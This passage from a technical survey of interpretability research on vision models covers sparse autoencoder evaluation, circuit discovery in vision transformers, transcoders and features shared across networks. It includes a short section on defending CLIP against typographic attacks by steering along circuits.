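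3. Find the ten images with the highest average activation for one feature. Give a language model the captions and activations for five of them, on a scale from 0 to 10, and ask what the feature responds to.
4. Give the model this explanation and the captions of the other five images and five random ones. Ask it to predict the activation in each of the 160 squares.
5. Calculate the Pearson correlation between the predictions $p_i$ and the true activations $a_i$:

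$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(p_i - \bar{p})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2 \sum_i (p_i - \bar{p})^2}}$$

In an invented example with only four squares, the explanation is "water":

| Square | Caption | True activation | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | rippled water | 8 | 8 |
| Wet rock | rough grey stone | 6 | 2 |
| Sky | smooth blue surface | 2 | 6 |
| Bird | brown feathers | 0 | 0 |

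Both columns average 4. The products of the deviations add up to 16 − 4 − 4 + 16 = 24, and each column's squared deviations add up to 40, so the score is 24/40 = 0.6. If the caption for the third square had mentioned the sky, the model might have predicted 2, and the score would have been 0.84 for the same feature and explanation.

The correlation ignores scale, so halving every prediction would leave the score unchanged. One real feature scored 0.76 with the explanation "green vegetation", although the model predicted 8 or 9 for several squares with a true activation of 5. The squares the model was given to write that explanation included a cloudy sky with an activation of 6, higher than the 5 for a field of grass. A good score therefore doesn't mean the explanation covers everything the feature responds to. Half of the test images are random, so an explanation can get a positive score by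 separating them from the top images, even if it gets the location within each image wrong.

Chiaburu and colleagues applied the method to an ImageNet-style vision transformer (ViT), DINOv2 and SigLIP, which, like CLIP, was trained on captions. They used bird photographs from CUB, images from 100 ImageNet classes and object photographs from Caltech 101. Each dictionary had 12,288 entries. They excluded rarely active entries and scored the 200 with the highest average activation, so the scores provide little evidence about rare, specific features.

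Shuffling the captions lowered the average score for one dictionary from 0.35 to −0.01, so the predictions depend on what the captions describe. The average for the same dictionary also varied with the language model, from 0.20 to 0.35 across six versions of Google's Gemma.

A user study with 16 valid participants also tested two features, one for branches and one for water. Participants saw the actual pictures, with activations reduced to three levels. Their predictions scored 0.51 on average for branches and 0.63 for water, compared with 0.66 and 0.88 for the language model. Across 14 test images, people's scores and the model's had a correlation of 0.62 (95 percent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). This suggests that the same images were hard for both, but two features are too few to show that the score ranks features as people would.

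### Metrics that disagree

The study compared three kinds of autoencoder. Besides the L1 and top-k versions, it included matching pursuit, which picks one entry at a time to explain whatever the previous entries left over. The table averages the published scores over the nine combinations of network and dataset:

| Autoencoder | Entries active per patch (%) | Autointerpretability | Monosemanticity |
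|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 50 | 0.26 | 0.040 |
| Top-k | 20 | 0.08 | 0.022 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.006 |

All three methods reconstructed the patch tokens well, explaining 89 to 99 percent of the variance. But the top-k code had about 2,460 active entries for a vector of 384 or 768 numbers, and the L1 code had more than 6,000. Only matching pursuit, with 100 active entries, gave what most researchers would call a sparse code, so the low scores of the other two are weak evidence against sparse autoencoders in general.

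Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that the usual metrics correlate neither with the autointerpretability score nor, with a few exceptions, with one another. These are the correlations with the autointerpretability score, calculated from the published averages for all 27 combinations of autoencoder, network and dataset:

| Metric | What it measures | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Monosemanticity | Similarity of the images that activate a feature | −0.33 |
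| Connectivity | Share of feature pairs active together in at least one image | 0.23 |
| Reconstruction | Share of variance explained | 0.22 |
| Density | Share of entries active | −0.18 |
| Coherence | Largest overlap between two directions | −0.16 |
| Distance from data | How far directions lie from real activations | 0.04 |

With 27 independent points, a correlation would need a magnitude of about 0.38 to be significant at the 5 percent level, so none of these is clearly different from zero. The true correlations may still differ from zero, and a strong nonlinear relationship can produce a weak correlation. Top-k autoencoders scored lowest for every network and dataset, and their density was between those of the other two types. Because each type had its own density, the experiment doesn't show whether density or design caused the difference.

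Three pairs of metrics correlated strongly: density with coherence (−0.91), density with distance from data (0.79), and coherence with distance from data (−0.86). These correlations mostly reflect differences between the L1 autoencoders and the other two types. The coherence of the L1 dictionaries was exactly 0.2111 for both ViT and SigLIP on all three datasets, probably because the same two entries never moved from their random starting directions. Connectivity was 1.0000 in 23 of the 27 combinations, so it had little variation to correlate with the other metrics.

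A more specific explanation for the disagreement with monosemanticity is the formula used to calculate it. Chiaburu and colleagues used Pach and colleagues' formula as published, which divides by the number of image pairs instead of their total weight. Under that formula, a feature that is fully active on a tenth of the images, all nearly identical, scores about 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Rarely active features therefore get low scores, which would explain why matching pursuit, the sparsest method, came last. The result is therefore only weak evidence about the version of the score that agreed with people's judgements in Pach and colleagues' user study.

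The same problem affects the comparison with raw neurons. In DINOv2, single coordinates had higher monosemanticity than features from an L1 autoencoder at all four layers tested, but this formula gives higher scores to the middling weights that coordinates get from rescaling. The sparse features scored higher on autointerpretability in the final layer, averaging 0.35 compared with 0.28 for the coordinates. In the three earlier layers, the researchers excluded 127 to 181 of the coordinates because the true and predicted activations were all zero, so those averages cover only the small number left.

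A score of 0.28 is surprisingly high for single coordinates of the residual stream. The top-k features for the same network and photographs scored 0.16. Scoring random directions would show how much of the sparse features' 0.35 is due to the features having a clear meaning.

### Matching features to human labels

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, avoided captions by using labels that people had already given to images. CUB labels birds with 312 attributes, such as a striped breast, and COCO labels 80 kinds of object in everyday scenes. The team trained autoencoders on the CLS tokens of CLIP and DINOv2 and treated each feature as either active or inactive on an image. They scored the match between a feature and a label with

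$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ counts the images that have the label and activate the feature, $FP$ those that only activate the feature, and $FN$ those that only have the label.

A dictionary may split one human concept across several features. Suppose only images 1 to 4 show a striped breast. Feature A is active on images 1 and 2, and feature B on images 3, 4 and 5. Their $F_1$ scores are 4/6 = 0.67 and 4/7 = 0.57, but together they cover images 1 to 5 and score 8/9 = 0.89. Klotz and colleagues search for such groups by taking the best feature, setting aside the labelled images it covers, and finding the feature that best matches the rest. They stop at three features, or earlier if the score stops improving. Larger dictionaries have more features that could match by chance, so the team subtracts the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size.

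A feature can still match a concept because it responds to something that often appears with it. One feature matched to "sports ball" was most active on four tennis pictures, including one with no visible ball. The team therefore used an image-editing model to make 2,933 pairs of bird pictures that differ in one attribute, and 2,534 pairs of scenes in which one kind of object is removed. If the features matched to an attribute track it, they should switch on when the edit adds it and off when the edit removes it.

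Suppose 100 pairs of images show a bird before and after an edit that changes its breast from solid to spotted. The features for "spotted" switch on in 60 pairs and off in 10, an average change of +0.5. The features for "solid" switch on in 10 pairs and off in 40, an average change of −0.3. The edit score is the difference between these averages, 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8, out of a maximum of 2.

No type of autoencoder was best at every dictionary size. With CLIP on the bird photographs, nested dictionaries matched the labels best at 256 entries, BatchTopK at 512, top-k at 2,048, and JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each entry, at 4,096. Top-k had the best matches among the large dictionaries, but its edit score peaked at a small size and then fell sharply, so many of its matches at larger sizes were probably coincidental. JumpReLU's edit score stayed fairly steady. On COCO, nested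 dictionaries had lower edit scores than the others. On the birds, every type scored well below a linear probe trained on the labels, so CLIP's activations contain attribute information that no small group of features captured.

Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size. On the bird images, though, the best nested and BatchTopK dictionaries had fewer entries than CLIP's vector has coordinates, and larger ones reconstructed unseen images less well, which the team attributes to overfitting. With more training images, a larger dictionary might therefore work better.

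The features were also not fully selective. When an edit should have left an attribute unchanged, the features matched to it still switched on or off 21 percent of the time for birds and 12 percent for scenes. Faulty edits may explain some of these changes, since a blind check suggested that about a tenth of the bird pairs were invalid. The comparisons didn't include CLIP's own neurons, so they can't show whether sparse features match human concepts better than neurons do.

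### Metrics, features or captions?

A low autointerpretability score may reflect a problem with the feature, the captions or the language model. If the scores don't correlate with another metric, the problem may be with that metric instead.

The case against the metrics is the strongest because part of it doesn't depend on captions. Klotz and colleagues calculated several metrics for trained autoencoders, an untrained one and random activations. Average monosemanticity hardly differed among the three, and a metric that compares the neighbourhoods of images before and after encoding was higher for the untrained autoencoder. Matches to human labels dropped clearly without training, and edit scores fell almost to zero, but these two measures don't always agree. Across autoencoders, better matches went with higher edit scores on the bird images, while on COCO the correlation was near zero for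 groups of features and negative for single features.

The captions are harder to judge. In the user study, people who saw the pictures did no better than a model given captions, so the captions were probably adequate for branches and water, which are easy to describe. Each caption also covers a square of 16 DINOv2 patches, and the method averages their activations. A feature for thin borders, like those Fel and colleagues found, could be perfectly consistent but very hard to predict from such captions.

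Comparing autoencoders on the same network and images is more informative about the features, because the captioner and language model stay the same. A generally poor captioner would lower all the scores, so it can't easily explain why top-k always scored lowest, unless top-k's features are harder to describe. Chiaburu and colleagues point out that newer models could work from the images directly. Repeating the test that way on the low-scoring features would show how much the captions had lowered their scores.

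### Different dictionaries from the same data

Even a feature that passes these tests may disappear when researchers retrain the autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured this in language models by keeping the data and its order the same and changing only the random starting weights. They paired the entries of two dictionaries one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity. They counted an entry as shared if its encoder and decoder directions were both matched to the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7.

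By this standard, two dictionaries of about 32,000 entries for Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42 percent of their entries. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent. Among nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35 percent of the entries in each appeared in none of the others. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than top-k dictionaries.

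For vision models, *Archetypal SAE* reports the average cosine similarity between dictionary entries from different runs after they are matched as well as possible. It was about 0.5 for top-k dictionaries trained on DINOv2 with four different seeds. The paper roughly describes this as half of the entries surviving a change of seed and half being new. The average would also be 0.5 if every entry had a partner 60 degrees away, so it can't be compared directly with the percentages for language models. In one example, the second most important entry for "rabbit" had no partner in another run with a similarity above 0.58.

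Archetypal dictionaries were about as stable as those from older methods. A relaxed version, which lets entries lie slightly outside the convex hull of real activations, was also as good as ordinary autoencoders at reconstructing activations. Stability makes it easier for two teams to study the same feature, though some of the agreement comes from restricting where entries can lie.

An unstable feature can still be meaningful. Many of the entries that Paulo and Belrose found in only one dictionary had explanations that predicted their activations well, including one for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. On average, though, entries that recurred in more dictionaries were easier to explain. They therefore treat a dictionary as one useful way of dividing up the activations, not as a complete list of the model's features.

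Unstable entries may also matter less to the network. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each entry was to reappear in a new run. Stable entries carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns. *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes a small, stable set of concepts in models that combine images and text.

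Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable dictionary entries reflect low-dimensional subspaces that do recur between runs. For example, one run might describe a plane with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another with (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The best pairing has a similarity of only 0.71, although both dictionaries span the same plane.

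## Circuits in vision transformers

A team spent months analyzing the curve circuit by hand, so researchers have tried to automate the search for circuits. In vision, most of these searches have looked for neurons. Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic discovery of visual circuits*, built a circuit for each concept from neurons in successive layers whose activations depend on one another. A newer method, *Certified Circuits* (2026), guarantees that limited changes to the example images won't alter which neurons it selects. A set of neurons doesn't show how information travels between them, so Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, searched for connections instead.

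### Pruning connections with Vi-CD

The Vi-CD method treats a vision transformer as a graph whose nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLP blocks and the final class scores. Each edge carries one component's output to one later component through the residual stream. Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can change what a head sends to one MLP block without changing what it sends to the others.

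Vi-CD makes the search manageable by giving all the heads in a layer a shared input node, although each head keeps its own output. In a network with 12 layers of 12 heads, this cuts the number of edges from about 11,600 to about 2,000.

The search also needs a version of each picture without the evidence for its class. Żukowska and colleagues used ImageNet photographs from which software had removed the main object and filled the gap with plausible background, a step called inpainting. If $x$ is the original picture, $\tilde{x}$ the inpainted one and $r_u$ the output of component $u$, a later component $v$ receives

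$$\mathrm{in}_v = \sum_u \big( i_{uv}\, r_u(x) + (1 - i_{uv})\, r_u(\tilde{x}) \big),$$

where $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge from $u$ to $v$ is in the circuit and 0 if it isn't. Edges outside the circuit therefore carry the values that they would have if the object were missing.

Suppose that three components write directly to the score for "zebra":

| Component | Original picture | Zebra inpainted | Loss if its edge is cut |
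|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe head | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Grass head | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| MLP block | 2 | 1.9 | 0.1 |

The full score is 5 + 3 + 2 = 10. Cutting the stripe head's edge lowers it to 1 + 3 + 2 = 6. If the search may cut any edge whose removal lowers the score by less than 0.2, it cuts the other two edges and keeps only the stripe head's, which leaves the circuit with a score of 5 + 3 + 1.9 = 9.9. Vi-CD tests the edges in a real model the same way, one at a time, and leaves each cut in place while it tests the next edge.

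The grass head supplies 3 of the 10 points but isn't in the circuit, because the inpainted picture still contains grass. Żukowska and colleagues intended this, since they wanted circuits for objects rather than backgrounds. But the inpainting therefore determines what counts as evidence for a class. If the software also removed the grass, the search would keep the grass head, even though the network would be the same. Background signals also still flow through the edges outside the circuit, so a small circuit doesn't recognise a zebra entirely on its own.

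### Faster estimates from gradients

Vi-CD has to run the network at least once for every edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which researchers developed for language models, estimates the effect of every edge from a few runs. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes it as a first-order approximation, which means that it assumes the score changes along a straight line:

$$\text{estimated effect} = \big(r_u(\tilde{x}) - r_u(x)\big)^T \nabla_v M$$

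Here $\nabla_v M$ is how quickly the score $M$ changes with the input to $v$.

The estimate can fail badly when a component's response levels off. Suppose a component outputs its input $a$ up to a maximum of 1, and $a$ is 3 for the original picture and 0 for the inpainted one. Patching lowers the output from 1 to 0, but the slope at $a = 3$ is zero, so EAP estimates no effect. A variant, EAP-IG, averages the slope at several points between the two inputs. At $a = 0.5$, 1.5 and 2.5 the slopes are 1, 0 and 0, which average to 1/3. Multiplying by the change of 3 in $a$ gives 1, the correct size of the effect.

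Żukowska and colleagues compared the three methods in two networks, a ViT-B trained on ImageNet labels and the OpenCLIP version of ViT-B/32. For each class, they searched for a circuit using 128 images that the network had classified correctly. They chose which edges to prune by the change in the class score, then measured faithfulness by accuracy. On ViT-B, Vi-CD's circuits kept nearly all of the accuracy with fewer than 10 percent of the edges. EAP did little better than random pruning. EAP-IG did better than EAP, but they report that its circuits needed about ten times as many edges as Vi-CD's for similar accuracy. The pattern was the same on OpenCLIP.

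This is good evidence that patching each edge is worth the extra computation, but the faithfulness test is fairly easy to pass. The test images for a class circuit all show that class, so a circuit that raised the "zebra" score for any large animal would pass. Żukowska and colleagues partly address this by merging the circuits for two classes, and report that the merged circuit can tell the classes apart without further training. They also chose each class's pruning threshold so that the circuit would keep more than 80 percent of the network's performance. The small number of edges needed is therefore more informative than the high accuracy, which is partly a result of how they chose the threshold.

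### Related classes and repeated searches

Żukowska and colleagues compared circuits by dividing the number of edges two circuits share by the number that appear in either one (IoU, or Jaccard similarity). In OpenCLIP, the circuits for two breeds of corgi overlapped much more with each other than with the circuit for revolvers, which was most similar to those for rifles and assault rifles. The search used no information about which classes are related, so these similarities suggest that the circuits reflect something about how the network processes objects.

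The search doesn't return the same circuit every time. When Żukowska and colleagues ran it 20 times per class with different samples of images, the circuits for a class typically had similarities of 0.6 to 0.8. When ten classes were pooled, 34.5 percent of edges appeared in at least 90 percent of the runs. Edges that start at attention heads were much less stable than the others.

They attribute the variation to redundancy in the network. Suppose two heads detect stripes, and a later MLP block responds fully if either of them does. Cutting the first head's edge changes nothing, because the second head still activates the block. The search then has to keep the second edge. If it had started with the second edge, it would have kept the first. Both one-edge circuits are faithful, but each omits one of the network's two routes.

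Redundancy is probably only part of the explanation. Similarity rose steadily as the number of pictures per search increased from 8 to 128, so some of the variation at 128 may still be sampling noise. Small differences early in a search can also grow, because each cut affects the tests that follow. Running the search on the same pictures in different orders would help separate these causes.

A search that removes edges with small effects can also miss signals that cancel. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) studied a small network that classifies handwritten digits. One neuron was very active on pictures of the digit 3 but contributed little to the score for "3", because strong positive and negative pathways beyond it cancelled. In Vi-CD, an edge can likewise lead to several later pathways. If one adds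 5 to the score and another subtracts 5, cutting the edge has no effect, so the search removes it.

### Steering with attack circuits

Żukowska and colleagues also searched for circuits behind typographic attacks on CLIP. They used the picture with the added word as $x$ and the same picture without it as $\tilde{x}$, so the search kept the edges that carry the effect of the word.

For each component that sends a signal along such an edge, they calculated $v$, the average difference that the text makes to its normalised output. They then removed part of this direction from the component's output $h$:

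$$h' = h - \alpha\, \mathrm{ReLU}(c)\, v, \qquad c = \frac{h^T v}{\|v\|^2}$$

If $h$ is (3, 4), $v$ is (1, 0) and the steering strength $\alpha$ is 1, then $c$ is 3 and the new output is (0, 4). The ReLU leaves outputs that point away from $v$ unchanged.

They averaged the results over 13 words that had worked well as attacks, in three layouts: one large word, many small ones, and words around the border. The table gives percentages before and after steering in OpenCLIP:

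| Layout | Attack succeeds | Accuracy on attacked pictures | Accuracy on normal pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large word | 39.1 → 2.8 | 34.7 → 50.0 | 57.0 → 55.8 |
| Small words | 39.4 → 1.6 | 34.7 → 49.1 | 57.1 → 55.7 |
| Border | 39.5 → 3.1 | 34.4 → 45.0 | 57.1 → 49.9 |

The steering strength was chosen to reduce the attack's success rate by 90 percent, so the size of that reduction is not a finding. At that strength, the defence lowered normal accuracy by little more than one point in two layouts and by about seven in the third. Steering along random edges reduced the attack's success much less consistently, and steering along edges outside the circuit sometimes increased it.

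Steering also worked when it was limited to edges into early layers. Hufe and colleagues had found that the heads carrying text to the CLS token are all in the second half of the network. These results are compatible if patch tokens represent the text early and the CLS token receives it later.

The control was less favourable in a second experiment, which used the RoCOCO benchmark. RoCOCO adds danger-related words, such as names of weapons, to captions and measures how often harmless pictures retrieve these captions. Steering with the circuits for three kinds of gun lowered the rate from 11.7 percent to about 5 percent and barely affected ordinary retrieval. But steering along the same number of random edges lowered it to about 9 percent, so about two fifths of the improvement didn't depend on finding the right circuit.

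Żukowska and colleagues write that both experiments change the sending component's output. If every later component receives the changed output, the results are stronger evidence for the choice of components than for the choice of connections between them.

### Transcoders and replacement models

A Vi-CD circuit might show that a head in layer 7 sends something to the MLP block in layer 9, but not what it sends. Replacement models are meant to make the nodes interpretable by substituting sparse features for parts of the network.

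Researchers usually replace an MLP block with a transcoder, the kind of small network that Ding and colleagues used to trace icons. A transcoder takes the block's input and predicts the block's output as a sum of a few dictionary entries, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input (*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, 2026). Each transcoder feature reads one direction and writes another, so researchers can calculate how much one feature contributes to a later one. If a "stripes" feature has an activation of 2 and writes (1, 0), and a later "zebra" feature reads (0.5, 0.3), the direct contribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

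This calculation works only if everything between the two features is linear. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes how researchers meet this condition in language models. They fix the attention weights and layer normalisation scales at their values for one input, and add back the transcoders' reconstruction error. The resulting model gives exactly the same output as the original for that input, but not for others.

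The exact match isn't evidence that the transcoders are good, because the added error would produce it even if their weights were random. Because the attention weights are fixed, the circuit also can't explain why a head attended to one patch rather than another. The training data can also cause problems, since Ding and colleagues trained their transcoders on ImageNet photographs but traced circuits for icons, which look quite different.

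### Circuits between features in the residual stream

In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders. They trained them on the residual stream after each layer of DINOv2, CLIP and a ViT trained on labelled images, then looked for links between features in neighbouring layers. They averaged each feature's activation over all the tokens, which makes the circuits much smaller but loses information about where in the image one feature influenced another.

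They estimated the importance of a link from feature $u$ to feature $d$ as

$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\, \frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\, (u - u'),$$

where $m$ is the class score relative to the average score and $u'$ is the feature's median activation. If $u$ is 3 above its median, $d$ rises by 0.5 for each unit of $u$, and the score rises by 2 for each unit of $d$, the importance is 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3. The search picks the most important features in the last layer, then the features in the layer before with the strongest links to those, and so on back to the start. Vision transformers have noisy gradients, so the team also applied a correction to them. A circuit takes a few seconds per picture.

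To measure faithfulness, they set every feature outside the circuit to its median and calculated how much of the class score survived:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty})}{m(\text{full}) - m(\text{empty})}$$

If the score is 12 with all the features, 2 with none and 10 with the circuit, faithfulness is 8/10 = 80 percent. The table gives averages over a range of circuit sizes, for 1,500 ImageNet pictures:

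| Circuit made of | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse features | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |
| Neurons | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| Random sparse features | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |

The features clearly did better than the neurons. But the neurons are a weak comparison if, as the design suggests, they are coordinates of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. The gradient correction also made a large difference. Without it, CLIP's sparse features scored only 52.2 percent.

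Faithfulness depends only on the final score, so Kim and colleagues also tested the links inside the circuit. When they removed the chosen features from one layer, the activations of the chosen features in later layers fell by about 54 percent on average, compared with 31 to 36 percent for random circuits. The links therefore reflect real influence, but much of the drop would happen with almost any features.

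The circuits are easy to interpret. For a picture of a Granny Smith apple, the most important features up to layer 5 respond to green. Features for round shapes appear by layer 6, and features for round fruit by layer 8. In layer 9, a feature specific to Granny Smiths combines the colour and the shape. Another circuit goes from colour-contrast features to line features and then to curve features, much like the one that Olah and colleagues found in InceptionV1's weights.

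These diagrams show only three features per layer, while the faithfulness scores average over many circuit sizes, so the scores don't measure how much of the decision those three features explain. Some nodes are error terms, which stand for whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Many of the strongest links join features with nearly the same direction, where the residual stream carries a feature forward without new computation. Where a new feature does appear, the circuit shows what it depends on but not which heads or MLP blocks produced it, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge.

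Their best evidence is that a circuit from one picture can identify a feature that also matters for new pictures of the same class. In the circuit for one picture of a freight car, the final "freight car" feature drew on features for containers, wheels and graffiti. Graffiti is common on freight cars but isn't part of what makes something one. For this and six other ImageNet classes, the team found the misleading feature from a single picture and removed it from the network. The network then got better at separating pictures of the real object from pictures of only the misleading cue, with its score rising from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect. Its ImageNet accuracy fell only from 84.9 to 84.8 percent. An existing method that analyses all the training pictures of a class reached a separation score of 0.917.

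### Cross-layer transcoders

A cross-layer transcoder predicts each MLP block's output from the sparse features of that layer and all earlier ones. If $z_i$ contains the features in layer $i$, the prediction for layer $j$ is

$$\hat{y}_j = \sum_{i \leq j} z_i W^{i \to j}.$$

Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained cross-layer transcoders on CLIP's ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, using three image datasets and three ways of keeping the features sparse. The transcoders explained 85 to 95 percent of the variance in the MLP outputs, averaged over layers. The middle layers were the hardest to reconstruct.

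They then ran CLIP with the transcoders in place of the MLP blocks, without adding the errors back. This is a much harder test than matching the original on one input, because each layer's mistakes affect the next. The table gives accuracy for ViT-B/32 with 128 active features per token, in percent:

| MLP blocks replaced | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7 | 80.4 |
| All 12 layers, CLS token only | 61.7 | 80.9 |
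| Last 5 layers, all tokens | 62.1 | 80.4 |
| Last 9 layers, all tokens | 54.8 | 75.4 |
| All 12 layers, all tokens | 51.1 | 68.9 |

The good result for the CLS token may not depend on accurate MLP outputs, because Gandelsman and colleagues had found that averages could replace the MLP blocks' direct contributions to that token with little loss of accuracy. Using averages in the same experiment would show how much the transcoders add. Replacing late layers is also an easier test, since CLIP's output comes from the CLS token and a late change to a patch token has few layers left in which to reach it. A substitute for the network has to work when everything is replaced, and in that test ViT-B/32 lost more than ten points on both collections. ViT-B/16, which uses smaller patches, did better. Its best transcoder lowered accuracy on ImageNet-100 only from 84.3 to 83.1 percent.

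A replacement model can also match the original's accuracy while giving different answers. On CIFAR-100, replacing CLIP's last five MLP blocks for the patch tokens changed accuracy by 0.05 points but changed the answer for 15 percent of the pictures. The two models made mistakes on different pictures, so a circuit traced in the replacement could describe a decision that CLIP never made.

Chatzoudis and colleagues report how much each layer contributes to later ones, not circuits between individual features. Most of each MLP output came from features in the same layer for patch tokens, but from many layers for the CLS token. On ImageNet-100, keeping only the four layers that contributed most to the final MLP output preserved accuracy, while removing just the highest-contributing layer lowered it from 80.5 to 74.9 percent. On COCO, removing the highest-contributing layer lowered performance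 by only 0.3 points, so a high contribution score doesn't always mean that CLIP needs that layer.

These contributions describe how the transcoder builds its prediction, which may differ from how CLIP computes the output. For example, CLIP might detect fur in layer 3, a muzzle in layer 6 and a dog in layer 9. If fur alone usually predicts the output of layer 9, a cross-layer transcoder could go straight from layer 3 to layer 9 and skip the muzzle. It would then reconstruct layer 9's output well but give a wrong explanation of how CLIP computes it.

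In language models, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that transcoders reconstructed MLP outputs better than some models that kept a small set of the original neurons. But when each substitute ran in place of the MLP blocks, the transcoders changed the language model's predictions more than any of the neuron-based models did. A similar comparison in a vision transformer would test whether replacement models need a new dictionary, or whether a sparse selection of the network's own neurons would give more faithful circuits.

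## Which features recur across networks

Most of the findings so far come from one network or a few closely related ones. When Olah and colleagues claimed in 2020 that features recur across networks, they called their evidence anecdotal. A proper test needs a rule for deciding when two networks have the same feature, since neuron 300 in one network has no particular relation to neuron 300 in another.

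### Matching neurons by where they are active

Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023), in *Rosetta Neurons*, looked for neurons that are active in the same places on the same images. They compared image networks with GANs, which turn random numbers into pictures:

1. Generate 1,600 pictures with a GAN and record the activation maps of its neurons. Run the pictures through an image network and record its maps too.
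2. Resize the maps to a common grid. For every pair of neurons, calculate the Pearson correlation over all pictures and positions.
3. Keep a pair only if each neuron is among the other's five most strongly correlated partners.
4. Repeat this for more image networks, keep the GAN neurons that have a partner in all of them, and group near-duplicates.

Because correlation ignores scale, neurons with very different ranges of output can still match. The third step removes pairs in which one neuron is vaguely similar to many others. If neuron B is A's best partner, with a correlation of 0.6, but B correlates more strongly with five other neurons, this step drops the pair. But the rule sets no minimum correlation, so even two unrelated networks will produce some matches.

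The five image networks were a ResNet-50 trained on labels, a convolutional and a transformer version of DINO, a masked autoencoder, and CLIP's ResNet-50. The three GANs were BigGAN, StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN-XL. A comparison typically produced about 50 shared concepts. For pictures of tench, a kind of fish, these included the fish and a person's head, hand and shirt, as well as contours, shading and skin tone.

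The researchers also searched for GAN inputs that lowered the activation of a chosen neuron. This emptied a glass of beer in one picture and removed the food from a plate in another, so those neurons' activations vary with what the GAN draws. The experiment doesn't show that the matching neurons in image networks affect those networks' outputs.

Two networks can also share a mistake. In one matched pair, both neurons seemed to detect dogs' tongues, but in a picture with no tongue, they were active where the tongue would normally be. Agreement between networks is therefore weak evidence that a neuron's label is right.

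### Shared neurons in larger networks

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, repeated the search with transformers of 80 million to 5 billion parameters. They matched OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio (a family of masked autoencoders) with image generators of similar size on 50,000 generated pictures. They also tightened the rule by requiring each neuron in a pair to be the other's best match.

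Larger networks had more shared neurons, but these made up a smaller fraction of the total. The number of shared neurons grew roughly as $N^{\alpha}$, where $N$ is the total number of neurons and $\alpha$ was between 0.5 and 0.7. With $\alpha = 0.6$, a network with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared ones, so the shared fraction falls by about 60 percent. The direction of the trend is more certain than the exponent because each curve for vision models has only three or five points, although the fits are close ($R^2$ around 0.99).

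DINOv3 is an exception, with no steady increase in shared neurons. Dravid and colleagues suspect the cause is an extra training constraint that pushes its intermediate representations to match statistics from earlier in training. If so, the number of features a network shares with others depends on its training objective as well as its size.

The team asked GPT-5.4 whether the 20 images that most activated each neuron had one visual feature in common. As OpenCLIP models grew, the proportion of neurons judged monosemantic rose among shared neurons and fell among the rest. This may help explain why Zimmermann and colleagues found that larger models were no easier to understand, because they tested neurons in general, and shared neurons are a minority that shrinks as models grow. Like earlier scores, these do not cover weaker activations.

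To explain both trends, the researchers propose that a network has a limited budget for giving features their own neurons. Let $s_r$ be how strongly the $r$-th most important feature stands out from everything else in its best neuron. If importance falls off as $r^{-\beta}$ and extra clarity brings diminishing returns, the best allocation is

$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1 \quad \text{for } r < r_0,$$

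and zero for less important features. The cut-off $r_0$ grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. Suppose that $\beta$ is 2 and $r_0$ is 100. The 50th feature then has a clarity of $2^2 - 1 = 3$, and the 150th has none. Quadrupling the number of neurons roughly doubles $r_0$ to 200, which raises the 50th feature to 15 and gives the 150th a clarity of about 0.8. More features become clear enough to match across networks, and those that were already clear become clearer.

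The observed exponents would require a $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2. The model assumes $\beta$ rather than predicting it, so the exponents are a weak test of the model. The growing gap between shared and other neurons is better evidence for it.

### One dictionary for three networks

A method that matches single neurons misses features that networks store in other directions. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one sparse autoencoder on the patch tokens of DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT trained on ImageNet labels. Each network has its own encoder $\Psi^{(i)}$ and decoder $D^{(i)}$, but all three use the same 6,144 entries. At each training step, the method picks one network $i$ at random, encodes its activations $A^{(i)}$, and uses that code to reconstruct the activations of all $M$ networks:

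$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \left\| A^{(j)} - \Psi^{(i)}\big(A^{(i)}\big) D^{(j)} \right\|_F$$

A code from SigLIP therefore has to predict DINOv2's activations for the same picture as well as SigLIP's own.

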